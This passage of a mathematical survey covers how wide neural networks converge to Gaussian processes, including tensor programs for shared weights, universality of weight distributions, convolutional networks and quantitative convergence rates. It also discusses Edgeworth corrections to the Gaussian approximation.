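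Matthews and colleagues allow the widths to grow at very different rates, such as n in the first layer and n² in the second. They tested three growth patterns in ReLU networks: equal widths, widths that increase towards the output, and widths that decrease towards it. For each pattern, they drew 2,000 networks, evaluated them at 10 random inputs, and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process. The distance between the two samples fell as the networks got wider for all three patterns. At a given width, it was larger for deeper networks.

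For the limit to be a Gaussian process, all the hidden layers must widen. If one of them keeps a fixed width, the conditional covariance in the layers after it stays random, and the limit is instead a composition of Gaussian processes, as in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020).

### Tensor programs and shared weights

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and uses the same weight matrix W at every step:

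h^(t) = W s^(t−1) + U x^(t) + b, s^(t) = σ(h^(t)).

Here x^(t) is the item at step t and s^(t) is the network's state. Conditioning on the previous layer no longer works. Because s^(t−1) depends on W, the entries of W are not independent Gaussians given that state.

*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) gives a method for networks that apply the same random matrix W at every step. Given the products of W with earlier states, the action of W is known on the span of those states, and W is still an independent Gaussian matrix on the directions orthogonal to them. The next product is therefore a linear combination of earlier products plus a fresh Gaussian vector. Because the number of steps stays fixed as the width n grows, the products are jointly close to Gaussian.

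To avoid needing a new proof for each architecture, Yang writes a network as a program with three operations: multiply a vector by a random matrix, take a linear combination of approximately Gaussian vectors, and apply a function to each coordinate. The covariance between two products, Wh and W′h′, is C_W E[h h′] per coordinate if W and W′ are the same matrix, and zero if they are different matrices. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so its pre-activations at different steps are correlated.

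Yang's main theorem is a law of large numbers for these programs. Let g¹, …, g^M be the program's Gaussian-like vectors, each with n coordinates. For any function ψ that satisfies a certain exponential growth bound, the average of ψ(g¹_α, …, g^M_α) over the coordinates α converges to E ψ(Z), where Z is a Gaussian vector with the covariances from the rule. The last step is the same as in Hanin's proof. Given the final state, the outputs are Gaussian, and their covariance is an average that converges to a constant.

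Yang fed two sentences, of seven and nine words, to a recurrent network with 1,000 units. The network produces one output after each word, so the theory predicts a joint Gaussian distribution for the 16 outputs. Across 100,000 random networks, the joint distribution of the two sentences' final outputs closely matched the prediction.

The four approaches prove different things:

| | Widths | Weights | Activation function | Convergence | Architecture |
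|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One after another | Independent, mean zero | Any for which the central limit theorem holds | Finitely many inputs | Fully connected |
| Matthews and colleagues | Together | Gaussian | Continuous, at most linear growth | Countably many inputs | Fully connected |
| Yang | Together | Gaussian | Growth below exp(C\|x\|^(2−ε)) | Finitely many inputs | Feedforward and recurrent |
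| Hanin | Together | Independent, mean zero, all moments finite | Derivative grows at most polynomially | Whole function on a bounded region | Fully connected |

Yang's theorem is qualitative, and the convergence rates in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* require activation functions with bounded slope.

The 2019 version also excludes networks that use both W and its transpose when computing the output. If W has entries of variance 1/n, then WᵀWx is approximately x plus a Gaussian vector, so its coordinates need not be even roughly Gaussian.

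Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are a more important exception. They combine vectors using scores computed from inner products of vectors of length d. Yang divides each inner product by d, which makes it an average that converges to a constant. Transformers usually divide by √d, so the scores stay random as d grows and the conditional covariance of the layer's output does not concentrate. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) shows that the limit in this case is a heavy-tailed mixture of Gaussians. Whether Yang's result covers "any architecture", as its title claims, therefore depends on how the network scales its attention scores.

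### Which weight distributions give the same limit

Hanin completes his proof with the Lindeberg exchange, which replaces the last layer's general weights with Gaussian ones, one hidden unit at a time. Each replacement changes the outputs by an amount of order n^(−1/2). In a Taylor expansion of a smooth test function of the outputs, the first- and second-order terms agree on average because the two kinds of weight have the same mean and variance. The third-order term is of order n^(−3/2), so n replacements change the test function's expected value by only about n^(−1/2).

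After this exchange, the last layer is Gaussian and the earlier layers affect the output only through the conditional covariance S. The mean and variance of S depend on the joint distribution of at most two units in the layer below. By induction, those units have the same limiting joint distribution under general and Gaussian weights, so S tends to the same limit K in both cases.

This detour through pairs of units is necessary because the error of the exchange also grows with the cube of the number of outputs. That growth is harmless when the number is fixed, but in a hidden layer it is the width n, so the bound becomes n³/√n, which diverges. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a direct exchange would work only if each hidden layer were much wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width. They instead use the smoothing effect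 of the Gaussian weights already in place above the layer to obtain convergence rates for layers of equal width. Their method needs only three finite moments for the weights after the first layer, but the activation function must be bounded and smooth, which excludes ReLU.

Universality applies to weights that reach a unit through a sum of many terms. Golikov and Yang, in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (2022), give a simple rule based on how many dimensions of a parameter array grow with the width. A hidden weight matrix is n by n, so two dimensions grow, and only the mean and variance of its entries matter. First-layer weights and hidden biases have one growing dimension, and their full distribution can affect the limit. (The paper's abstract gives these two answers the wrong way round.)

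The limiting kernel of a ReLU network can depend on the distribution of the first-layer weights, even when their mean and variance are fixed. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, Gaussian first-layer weights give a kernel value of 1/π, about 0.318, for any two orthogonal unit-length inputs. If each first-layer weight is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, which has the same mean and variance, the value depends on the pair. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit's two pre-activations are independent signs, so the kernel value is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. For the inputs (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, one of the two pre-activations is always zero, so the kernel value is 0. The limit is a Gaussian process in every case, but with sign weights its kernel depends on the direction of the inputs as well as the angle between them.

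This effect weakens when the input has many coordinates of similar size, because the first layer then also sums many small terms. Giovagnini and colleagues avoid it by assuming Gaussian first-layer weights, whereas Hanin allows non-Gaussian ones and starts the kernel recursion from their actual distribution.

Golikov and Yang also class output weights among the sensitive parameters. This is consistent with Hanin's theorem because their rule also covers training and networks that reuse weights. In one example, the same n weights serve as both input and output weights of a one-hidden-layer network, and the activation function is zero outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. With weights of ±1 the output is zero, while with Gaussian weights it tends to a positive constant, about 0.03. At initialisation, when the output weights are independent of everything else, the output is a sum over n units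 and only the variance of those weights affects the limit.

### Convolutional networks with non-Gaussian weights

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Each layer has many channels, and each channel contains one value per position. The width is the number of channels, which grows while the number of positions stays fixed. Because the filters are shared, values at different positions in a channel remain dependent even in the limit, so it is natural for a central limit theorem to treat each channel as a single random vector.

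*Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026) proves that the outputs of such networks tend to a Gaussian process even when the weights are not Gaussian. The networks have no biases, and their weights are independent with mean zero and identically distributed within each layer. The operations between layers, which can include activation, padding and pooling, must be continuous and grow no faster than some power r ≥ 1 of their input. In a network with L hidden layers, the weights leading out of layer ℓ must have a finite moment of order q r^(L−ℓ), where layer 0 is the input.

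For convergence at finitely many inputs, any q > 2 is enough. ReLU and ordinary pooling have linear growth (r = 1), so slightly more than a finite variance suffices for the weights in every layer. If the operations have quadratic growth and there are two hidden layers, the weights after the second hidden layer need a finite moment of order q, the weights between the hidden layers need one of order 2q, and the first-layer weights need one of order 4q, which is more than eight. Earlier weights need higher moments because each later layer raises their values to a higher power.

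For convergence of the whole function, the theorem also requires q to exceed the number of input coordinates, and it requires a local bound on how fast the operations can change. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates. Gaussian, uniform and ±1 weights satisfy the moment condition because all their moments are finite. Weights from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom have finite moments only below order five, so they satisfy the condition for finitely many images but not for the whole function. The large moment requirement comes from the Kolmogorov–Chentsov continuity criterion, and the theorem does not show that convergence fails without it.

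The proof combines conditioning with exchangeability and does not replace the weights with Gaussian ones. Given the previous layer, the terms in a weighted sum of outputs are independent and have mean zero. Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem bounds the difference between the sum's characteristic function and that of a Gaussian with the same conditional variance. With C channels and a moment of order p between 2 and 3, the average difference at each fixed argument t is of order C^(1−p/2), so it goes to zero as C grows.

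Bassetti and De Palma show that the conditional variance concentrates by using the fact that any fixed number of channels tends to independent copies of the limit, even though the layer as a whole may not be close to independent. They place the finite network and its limit on the same probability space so that each channel converges to its limiting copy. By exchangeability, every channel has the same expected error, so the average over all channels has an expected error no larger than a single channel's. The average over the limiting copies obeys the law of large numbers.

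Golikov and Yang's earlier theorem covers convolutional networks with non-Gaussian weights at finitely many inputs, but it requires weights with finite moments of all orders and very smooth activation functions. A variant in their supplement allows activation functions of bounded slope, including ReLU, but requires the weights to have tails at least as light as a Gaussian's. Bassetti and De Palma weaken both sets of conditions and also prove that the whole function converges. As in fully connected networks, the distribution of the first-layer weights affects the kernel of every later layer.

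## Bounding the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit

The Gaussian limit approximates a finite network well only if the network is wide enough, and a limit theorem does not determine how wide that is. Quantitative theorems do, by bounding the distance between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit by a constant times a negative power of the width n. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm, 2021) gave the first such bounds, for networks with one hidden layer, and sharper bounds for deep networks followed. At fixed depth and fixed inputs, the best possible rate is 1/n for Gaussian weights and n^(−1/2) for general weights.

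### What each distance controls

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest error in the probability of any event when one distribution replaces the other. The Wasserstein distance W_p is the smallest value of (E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p) over all ways of jointly drawing X from one distribution and Y from the other. W₁ also equals the largest error in the average of any function whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For vectors, the convex distance is the largest error in the probability of any convex set, such as a half-space, a box or a ball, so it is never larger than the total variation distance.

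The choice of distance can determine whether the error shrinks as n grows. The scaled sum of n fair coin flips takes at most n + 1 values, and a Gaussian variable takes any of those values with probability 0, so the total variation distance between them is 1 for every n. But W₁ is about 0.5/√n, and the error in P(X ≤ a) is at most about 0.4/√n. Total variation can also shrink when W₁ does not. A variable that equals n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise is within total variation 1/n of the constant 0, but W₁ between them is 1.

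None of these distances controls the relative error in the probability of a rare event. If a bound allows an error of 0.01 in a probability, an event with probability one in a million under the Gaussian limit could be ten thousand times more likely in the network.

### Why Gaussian weights give 1/n

Given its hidden layer, the example network's output is Gaussian with random variance S, which has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Let p_s be the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s. Away from zero, the output density is the average of p_S over S, and a Taylor expansion around s = 1 gives

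E p_S = p₁ + E[S − 1] ∂_s p₁ + ½ E[(S − 1)²] ∂_s² p₁ + ….

The first-order term vanishes because S has mean exactly 1. The derivative of p_s in s is half its second derivative in x, so the output density differs from p₁ by about 5/(8n) times the fourth derivative of p₁. The total variation distance is half the integral of the absolute difference, or about 0.88/n. The same expansion gives W₁ ≈ 0.94/n and an error of at most about 0.34/n in P(f ≤ a).

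For a single draw of the hidden layer, the output is Gaussian with variance S, and its total variation distance from a standard Gaussian averages about 0.43/√n. At n = 100 this is 0.043, compared with 0.009 for the output distribution over all draws. At n = 10,000 the distances are 0.0043 and 0.00009. The distribution over all draws is closer to Gaussian because draws with S above 1 make the output too spread out, draws with S below 1 make it too concentrated, and these errors cancel to first order in the mixture.

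The convergence rate cannot be better than 1/n in either W₁ or total variation distance. The exact characteristic function at t = 1 is the average of cos f, and it exceeds the Gaussian value by about 0.38/n. Since the slope of the cosine never exceeds 1, W₁ is at least about 0.38/n. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the total variation distance is at least about 0.19/n.

In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved matching upper and lower bounds of order 1/n on the distance from a Gaussian, in both total variation and W₁, for one output at one input and any fixed depth. In a deep network, the mean of the conditional variance can also differ from its limit K, but only by order 1/n. Correcting for this difference does not improve the rate, because the lower bound holds even for a Gaussian with exactly the network's variance.

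### Interpolating between the random covariance and its limit

The simplest way to compare a network with its limit is to build both from the same noise. In the example network, take f = √S·N and g = N with the same standard Gaussian N. The root mean square of f − g is about 1.1/√n, while the true W₂ distance is about 1.5/n. At n = 100, these are 0.11 and 0.015. This coupling overestimates the distance by a factor of order √n because every deviation of S from 1 adds to the estimate, whatever its sign. Basteri and Trevisan compared conditional and limiting covariances in this way, layer by layer, and proved a W₂ rate of n^(−1/2) for deep networks with Gaussian weights and activation functions of bounded slope. Favaro and colleagues report that Trevisan improved the rate to 1/n in 2023 for inputs on which the kernel is not degenerate.

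Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, obtained the same rate in total variation, with an interpolation inspired by Trevisan's work. Let A be the conditional covariance matrix of the outputs at a fixed list of inputs, and K its limit. The matrices

K_t = K + t(A − K), for t between 0 and 1,

lead from the limit to the network. Let X_t be Gaussian with covariance K_t given A. For a smooth function h, the average of h(X_t) changes at the rate

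½ Σ_ab E[(A_ab − K_ab) ∂_a∂_b h(X_t)].

At t = 0, X_t is independent of A, so only the mean difference E[A] − K contributes. The remaining terms are quadratic in A − K. The indicator function of an event is not differentiable, but integration by parts moves the derivatives onto the Gaussian density of X_t. This brings in the inverse of K_t, so the argument needs covariances that are bounded away from singular matrices.

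Celli and Peccati apply the idea to the relative entropy D, the average over network outputs of the logarithm of the ratio between the network's density and the Gaussian one. They prove

D ≤ C₁ ‖E[A] − K‖² + C₂ (E‖A − K‖⁸)^(1/2).

The mean difference is of order 1/n, so its square is of order 1/n². The fluctuation of A is of order n^(−1/2), so its eighth power averages to order n^(−4), and the square root of that average is also of order 1/n². In terms of the entropy D, Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(D/2), and Talagrand's inequality bounds W₂ by √(2λD), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of K. Both distances are therefore at most of order 1/n.

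In the example network, D is infinite at every width because the spike at zero leaves the output without a density. The fix is to set S to 1 whenever it falls below 1/2, which happens with exponentially small probability. The change therefore barely affects total variation, and the modified network has D ≈ 4.7/n². Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.5/n, while the true distance is 0.88/n. Celli and Peccati's main bound on the two distances likewise does not require A to be invertible.

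The result also covers Bayesian posteriors. Suppose the total variation distance between the network prior and the Gaussian prior is δ, the likelihood never exceeds M, and its average under the Gaussian prior is Z. The distance between the two posteriors is then at most 2Mδ/Z. For fixed data, the network's posterior therefore approaches that of the Gaussian process at rate 1/n. But M/Z can grow exponentially with the number of data points, so a width that makes the priors close may be far too small to make the posteriors close.

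### Stein's method and second-order Poincaré inequalities

Stein's method starts from an identity that only the standard Gaussian satisfies, E[g′(Z)] = E[Z g(Z)] for every well-behaved function g. To measure the error in the probability of an event B, one solves

g′(x) − x g(x) = 1_B(x) − P(Z ∈ B),

where 1_B(x) is 1 if x is in B and 0 otherwise. Substituting f for x and averaging gives P(f ∈ B) − P(Z ∈ B) = E[g′(f) − f g(f)]. The Gaussian distribution appears only through the equation for g, so no coupling is necessary.

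For the example network, applying the identity given the hidden layer turns E[f g(f)] into E[S g′(f)]. The error is then E[(1 − S) g′(f)]. The solution satisfies |g′| ≤ 2, so a crude estimate is 2E|S − 1|, about 3.6/√n. A better one uses the fact that S has mean 1. Let q(s) be the average of g′ under a Gaussian with variance s. Subtracting the constant q(1) changes nothing, and the error becomes

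E[(1 − S)(q(S) − q(1))].

Averaging over a Gaussian makes q smooth even when g′ is not, and q changes by at most about 0.97|S − 1| near s = 1. The error is therefore at most about 0.97 × 5/n = 4.8/n. Favaro and colleagues prove an optimal bound of this kind for conditionally Gaussian variables in one dimension.

For several inputs, their version of Stein's method gave a rate of only n^(−1/2) in convex distance. They conjectured a rate of 1/n but noted that no existing multidimensional version of the method could handle the irregular functions that arise. Celli and Peccati's theorem settles the conjecture, since convex distance is at most total variation distance.

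Second-order Poincaré inequalities apply Stein's method to any smooth function F of independent standard Gaussians. The ordinary Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of F by the average squared length of its gradient. A function with zero second derivatives is linear, and a linear function of Gaussians is exactly Gaussian. Chatterjee's 2009 inequality makes this quantitative:

d_TV ≤ (2√5/σ²) (E‖∇F‖⁴)^(1/4) (E‖∇²F‖⁴)^(1/4),

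where σ² is the variance of F, and the last norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.

A network with Gaussian weights is such a function. In the linear network n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j z_j, the squared length of the gradient is (1/n) Σ_j (v_j² + z_j²), which is close to 2. The only nonzero second derivatives are the mixed ones in v_j and z_j, and each equals n^(−1/2), so the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is n^(−1/2). The inequality gives an upper bound of about 6.3/√n, or 0.63 at n = 100. The actual distance is about 0.35/n, or 0.0035 at the same width.

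Bordino, Favaro and Fortini (2023), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of Gaussian neural networks via second-order Poincaré inequalities*, used Vidotto's refinement of the inequality, which replaces the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix with products of its rows. That eigenvalue is hard to compute for nonlinear networks because it is a maximum over all the units. They obtained explicit constants and a rate of n^(−1/2) in W₁, total variation and the error in P(f ≤ a). Favaro and colleagues later improved this rate, which the 2023 paper had described as optimal, to 1/n. The inequality gives only the slower rate because it bounds the size of a random quantity that plays the role of S − 1, and so misses the cancellation between positive and negative deviations. It also needs two derivatives of the activation function, which excludes ReLU. Its advantage is that it reduces the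 problem to calculus, whatever the structure of F.

### General weights and the third cumulant

Suppose the output weights of the example network equal 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5. They have mean 0 and variance 1, like the Gaussian weights, but their third moment is 1.5. The third cumulant of f is E[v³]E[h³]/√n, where v is an output weight and h is a hidden unit's output. It is about 3.4/√n for these weights and zero for Gaussian weights.

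A third cumulant κ₃ adds −iκ₃t³/6 to the logarithm of the characteristic function. At t = 1, this makes the average of sin f about −0.34/√n, while the average of sin Z is zero. W₁ is therefore at least about 0.34/√n, and total variation is at least about 0.17/√n. At n = 10,000, W₁ is at least about 0.0034, more than thirty times its value for Gaussian weights. So no theorem that covers all weight distributions can give a better rate than n^(−1/2).

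Skewed weights between hidden layers have a similar effect. If the weights into the second layer of a two-layer ReLU network have the distribution above, the pre-activations there have third cumulant 3.4/√n. This raises the mean of 2 max(z, 0)² by about 0.9/√n, so the output variance at n = 100 is about 1.09, even if the output weights are Gaussian. For symmetric weights, such as ±1 with equal probability, these third cumulants are zero, and the bounds from the general theorems may be loose.

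Three recent theorems give rates for general weights. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) proves one that places no condition on the limiting kernel and requires of the activation function only that its slope be bounded. If all moments of the weights are finite, the W₁ rate for L hidden layers of widths comparable to n is n^(−1/6^L + ε) for any ε > 0. Ignoring ε, this is n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer and n^(−1/36) for two, and the latter is about 0.68 at a width of a million.

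The loss comes from their choice of intermediate distance, which uses only test functions with three bounded derivatives. Suppose this distance is δ. Smoothing a test function of slope 1 over a scale r introduces an error of order r, and the smoothed function's third derivative is of order 1/r², so the total error is about r + δ/r². Choosing r = δ^(1/3) minimizes the order of this error, which is then δ^(1/3). The proof repeats this step at every layer and loses a further square root each time. They expect the optimal rate under classical conditions to be n^(−1/2), but think this rate may fail without assumptions on the kernel.

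*Wide neural networks with general weights* proves a rate of n^(−1/2) by assuming Gaussian biases. For one input, the bound is in total variation and W₁. For several inputs, it is in convex distance and requires conditions on the kernel and on the derivative of the activation function. The proof uses a form of Stein's method for functions of independent variables. This form uses the change in the output when one variable is swapped for an independent copy, instead of derivatives. All the constants are explicit, so the bound also holds when depth grows slowly with width. The introduction reports a rate of L/n for bounded activation functions at one input. At fixed depth, that rate cannot hold for skewed weights in general. For example, the sigmoid function is bounded and positive, so E[h³] > 0, and with skewed weights the output's third cumulant is of order n^(−1/2).

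Giovagnini and colleagues replace general weights with Gaussian ones layer by layer. They also obtain a rate of n^(−1/2) in total variation and W₁ when the biases are Gaussian. Their W₂ bound is weaker. The introduction to their paper gives its rate as about n^(−1/4), but the theorem contains the term (Σ_k n_k^(−1/2))^(1/4), which is of order n^(−1/8) when the widths are equal.

### Discrete weights and total variation

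If all the weights are discrete and there are no biases, the output takes only countably many values. The set of these values has probability 1 for the network and probability 0 for the Gaussian limit, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 at every width.

Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, weights of ±1 and the input (1, 0). Each unit contributes 0 or ±√2 to the sum, so the output is an integer multiple of √(2/n). The spacing between values shrinks with the width, and W₁ is about 0.35/√n, but the output never has a density. A bias adds a Gaussian variable b of variance C_b to the output and smooths out the gaps. For any two variables X and Y independent of b,

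d_TV(X + b, Y + b) ≤ W₁(X, Y)/√(2πC_b),

because shifting a Gaussian by a distance d changes it by at most d/√(2πC_b) in total variation. With C_b = 1, the bound for this network is about 0.14/√n. Gaussian biases thus turn a Wasserstein rate into a total variation rate of the same order.

Discrete output weights alone do not cause the problem. If the first layer is Gaussian and the output weights are ±1, the ReLU network's output has a density except for the spike of probability 2^(−n) at zero.

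### The non-degenerate kernel condition

The theorems with rate 1/n assume that the kernel is non-degenerate on the chosen inputs, meaning that the matrix of values K^(ℓ)(x_a, x_b) is invertible at every layer. For one input, this means only that the limiting variance is positive.

If the Gaussian limit's covariance matrix is singular, the limit lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. A finite network's outputs could lie outside that subspace with probability 1, which would make the convex distance 1 even if the Wasserstein distance is small. Favaro and colleagues avoid this for smooth activation functions by comparing the network with a Gaussian that has the network's own covariance. Some singular cases are harmless because the finite network's outputs lie in the same subspace as the limit. For example, a ReLU network without biases always satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), and its limit does too.

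Near-singular kernels also affect the constant in front of 1/n. Suppose the example network is evaluated at three inputs, x − δu, x and x + δu, where u is a unit vector orthogonal to x. A hidden unit is linear across these inputs unless its kink falls between them, which has probability about 2δ/π. With probability about exp(−2δn/π), no unit has its kink there, and f(x − δu) + f(x + δu) equals 2f(x) exactly. This equality has probability 0 in the Gaussian limit, so for δ = 0.001 and n = 100, both the total variation and the convex distance are at least about 0.94. The distance still shrinks at rate 1/n for these inputs, but only once n is much larger than 1/δ.

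The constant also depends on the number of inputs. In the convex-distance bound of Favaro and colleagues, it grows no faster than the 65/24 power of the product of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. They attribute this exponent to their method of proof.

### Rates for other architectures and a comparison

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* extends the shared-noise coupling to networks that reuse weight matrices. The coupling uses the same Gaussian noise to generate each new matrix product in the finite network and in its limit. For Gaussian weights, this gives a W_p rate of n^(−1/2). The result covers recurrent networks and, with an extension of the Tensor Programs language, some attention layers.

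The theorem bounds the error in a whole hidden layer divided by the square root of its width, and the rate n^(−1/2) is sharp for this error. In the second hidden layer of a ReLU network, all n pre-activations share the factor √S₁. The Euclidean norm of this layer, divided by √n, has standard deviation about 1.32/√n, compared with 0.71/√n in the Gaussian limit. The W₂ distance between the layer and its limit, both divided by √n, is therefore at least about 0.6/√n.

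*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) extends bounds of the Basteri–Trevisan type, which apply at initialisation, to the distance between a network with one hidden layer and its Gaussian limit during training.

The table lists the rates in terms of the common width n. Its last column gives a lower bound on the order of the distance for at least some networks the theorem covers.

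| Source | Weights | Activation | Inputs | Metric | Rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and colleagues | Gaussian, with random signs as output weights; one hidden layer | Polynomial | Whole sphere | W₁, maximum error | n^(−1/6) | Not matched |
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian | Bounded slope | Finitely many | W₂ | n^(−1/2) | 1/n |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Polynomial growth | One | Total variation, W₁ | 1/n | 1/n |
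| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Polynomial growth | Finitely many, non-degenerate | Convex | n^(−1/2) | 1/n |
| Trevisan | Gaussian | Bounded slope | Finitely many, non-degenerate | W_p | 1/n | 1/n |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian | Polynomial growth | Finitely many, non-degenerate | Total variation, W₂ | 1/n | 1/n |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | General | Bounded slope | Finitely many | W₁ | n^(−1/6^L + ε) | n^(−1/2) |
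| *Wide neural networks with general weights* | General, Gaussian biases | Bounded slope | One; finitely many | Total variation and W₁; convex | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | General after a Gaussian first layer, Gaussian biases | Bounded, three bounded derivatives | One | Total variation, W₁ | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* | Gaussian, reuse allowed | Bounded slope | Finitely many | W_p, including whole layers | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |

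### From finitely many inputs to the whole function

Total variation distance is not useful for comparing a ReLU network with its Gaussian limit as whole functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with probability 1, and a draw from the limit is piecewise linear with probability 0, so the distance between the two distributions is 1 at every width. Results for whole functions use weak convergence or Wasserstein distances.

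The width-independent bounds on f(x) − f(x′) from the earlier sections give convergence without a rate. They make the sequence of random functions tight, meaning that for every ε > 0, some compact set of functions contains each one with probability at least 1 − ε. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* also uses a bound of this kind to show that the limiting functions are locally Hölder continuous with any exponent below 1, so f(x) − f(x′) shrinks at least as fast as |x − x′| to that power.

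Eldan and colleagues obtained convergence rates by reducing the problem to finitely many dimensions. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree d, the network is a polynomial of degree at most d in its input. The coefficients of this polynomial form a random vector of fixed dimension, to which a quantitative central limit theorem applies. The maximum error over the sphere is of order n^(−1/6) when the activation is a general polynomial and n^(−1/2) when it is a single power. The constants in these bounds grow quickly with the input dimension n₀. For the activation z², the network is far from any Gaussian process unless its width is at least of order n₀³.

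For ReLU they first approximate the activation function by polynomials, and the rate drops to log log n/log n in mean square over the sphere. With n₀ = 784, the input size of a 28 × 28 image of a digit, their estimate guarantees an error of 0.1 only at a width of about 10^55, ignoring constants. A later bound by Klukowski, which Favaro and colleagues cite, is of order n^(−3/(4n₀ − 2)), where the exponent has magnitude below 0.001 at the same input size.

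Favaro and colleagues removed the input dimension from the exponent and extended the result to any depth. On a region of inputs, the conditional covariance S(x, x′) acts on functions as an infinite matrix. The shared-noise coupling gives W₂² ≤ E‖√S − √K‖², where the norm sums the squares of all the matrix entries. For finitely many inputs one can bound this by E‖S − K‖² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is of order 1/n. On a region the eigenvalues of K tend to zero, and that bound becomes infinite. Expanding the square instead gives

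‖√S − √K‖² ≤ |tr S − tr K| + 2 tr(√K) ‖S − K‖^(1/2).

The last factor is of order n^(−1/4), so W₂ is of order n^(−1/8). The bound requires the sum of the square roots of K's eigenvalues to be finite, which Favaro and colleagues show for ReLU networks on the sphere.

These bounds apply to the mean square error of the function over the region or, in Sobolev norms, of the function and its derivatives. For smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLU, a Sobolev embedding theorem bounds the maximum error by a norm with more than n₀/2 derivatives. The rate n^(−1/8) therefore also holds for the maximum error in the function and in any fixed number of its derivatives. Such bounds could lead to limit theorems for the number of critical points or the size of the set where the function is zero.

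Favaro and colleagues also proved a faster rate of n^(−1/2) in a weaker distance, d₂, which uses test functions with bounded second derivatives. *Functional second-order Gaussian Poincaré inequalities* gives a counterexample to their view that convergence in d₂ is equivalent to convergence in distribution. Let X_n be a vector in an infinite-dimensional space with n independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/n and the rest zero. Its d₂ distance from the zero vector is at most 1/(2√n), yet its length tends to 1. If the difference between the average squared lengths is added to d₂, convergence in the resulting distance is equivalent to convergence in W₂.

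In October 2026 Wiederhold and colleagues proved a lifting theorem that turns a bound at finitely many inputs into one for the whole function. They start from the Basteri–Trevisan bound for one hidden layer, which has the form C/√n for N inputs and width n. Here C is the typical size of the fluctuation in one unit's contribution to the N × N covariance matrix, divided by the square root of the smallest positive eigenvalue of K.

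For a polynomial activation function, the kernel has finite rank, so its positive eigenvalues grow in proportion to N as the inputs fill the region. The fluctuation also grows in proportion to N, so C grows as √N, and the bound √(N/n) is informative only if the width n exceeds the number of inputs N. Dividing the Euclidean distance by √N, which measures the error per input, makes the constant independent of N. The inputs can then become dense in the region, and the bounds for finite sets of inputs become a bound on the mean square error of the whole function. Because the network and its limit are both polynomials of bounded degree, the root mean square error bounds the maximum error up to a constant factor.

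The result is a W₂ rate of n^(−1/2) for the maximum error on any compact set of inputs, with an explicit constant. Earlier bounds achieved this rate only on the sphere. The method does not yet extend to ReLU because the ReLU kernel has infinite rank. As the inputs become denser, its smallest eigenvalue shrinks relative to N, and the constant grows without limit.

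## Correcting the Gaussian approximation with cumulants and Edgeworth expansions

The leading error of the Gaussian approximation has a known shape and size, so we can correct for it. An Edgeworth expansion does this by multiplying the Gaussian density by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the higher cumulants. For a network of width n with fixed depth and inputs, a single correction term reduces the total variation error from order 1/n to order 1/n².

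### The first correction

The logarithm of the example network's characteristic function is −t²/2 + (5/8)t⁴/n − …, and the central limit theorem keeps only −t²/2. Keeping the next term as well gives exp(−t²/2 + 5t⁴/(8n)). This function has no inverse Fourier transform, because its exponent becomes positive once t² exceeds 4n/5 and then grows without limit. Expanding the exponential of the small term avoids the problem:

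φ(t) ≈ exp(−t²/2) (1 + 5t⁴/(8n)).

The density is p(x) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−itx) φ(t) dt. Each factor of it inside this integral becomes a derivative −d/dx outside it, so t⁴ = (it)⁴ produces the fourth derivative of the standard Gaussian density p₁. Every derivative of a Gaussian is a polynomial times the same Gaussian, and these polynomials, up to sign, are the Hermite polynomials He_k. The fourth is He₄(x) = x⁴ − 6x² + 3, which gives

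p(x) ≈ p₁(x) [1 + (5/(8n)) He₄(x)].

For any symmetric output with variance 1, the coefficient is κ₄/24. The correction leaves the total probability and variance unchanged and raises the kurtosis to the correct value, 3 + 15/n. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (2021) includes every cumulant. The density is the exponential of a sum of derivatives acting on the Gaussian, and truncating that series gives the usual expansion.

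The total variation distance from the Gaussian is half the integral of the absolute correction:

d_TV ≈ (5/(16n)) ∫ |He₄(x)| p₁(x) dx.

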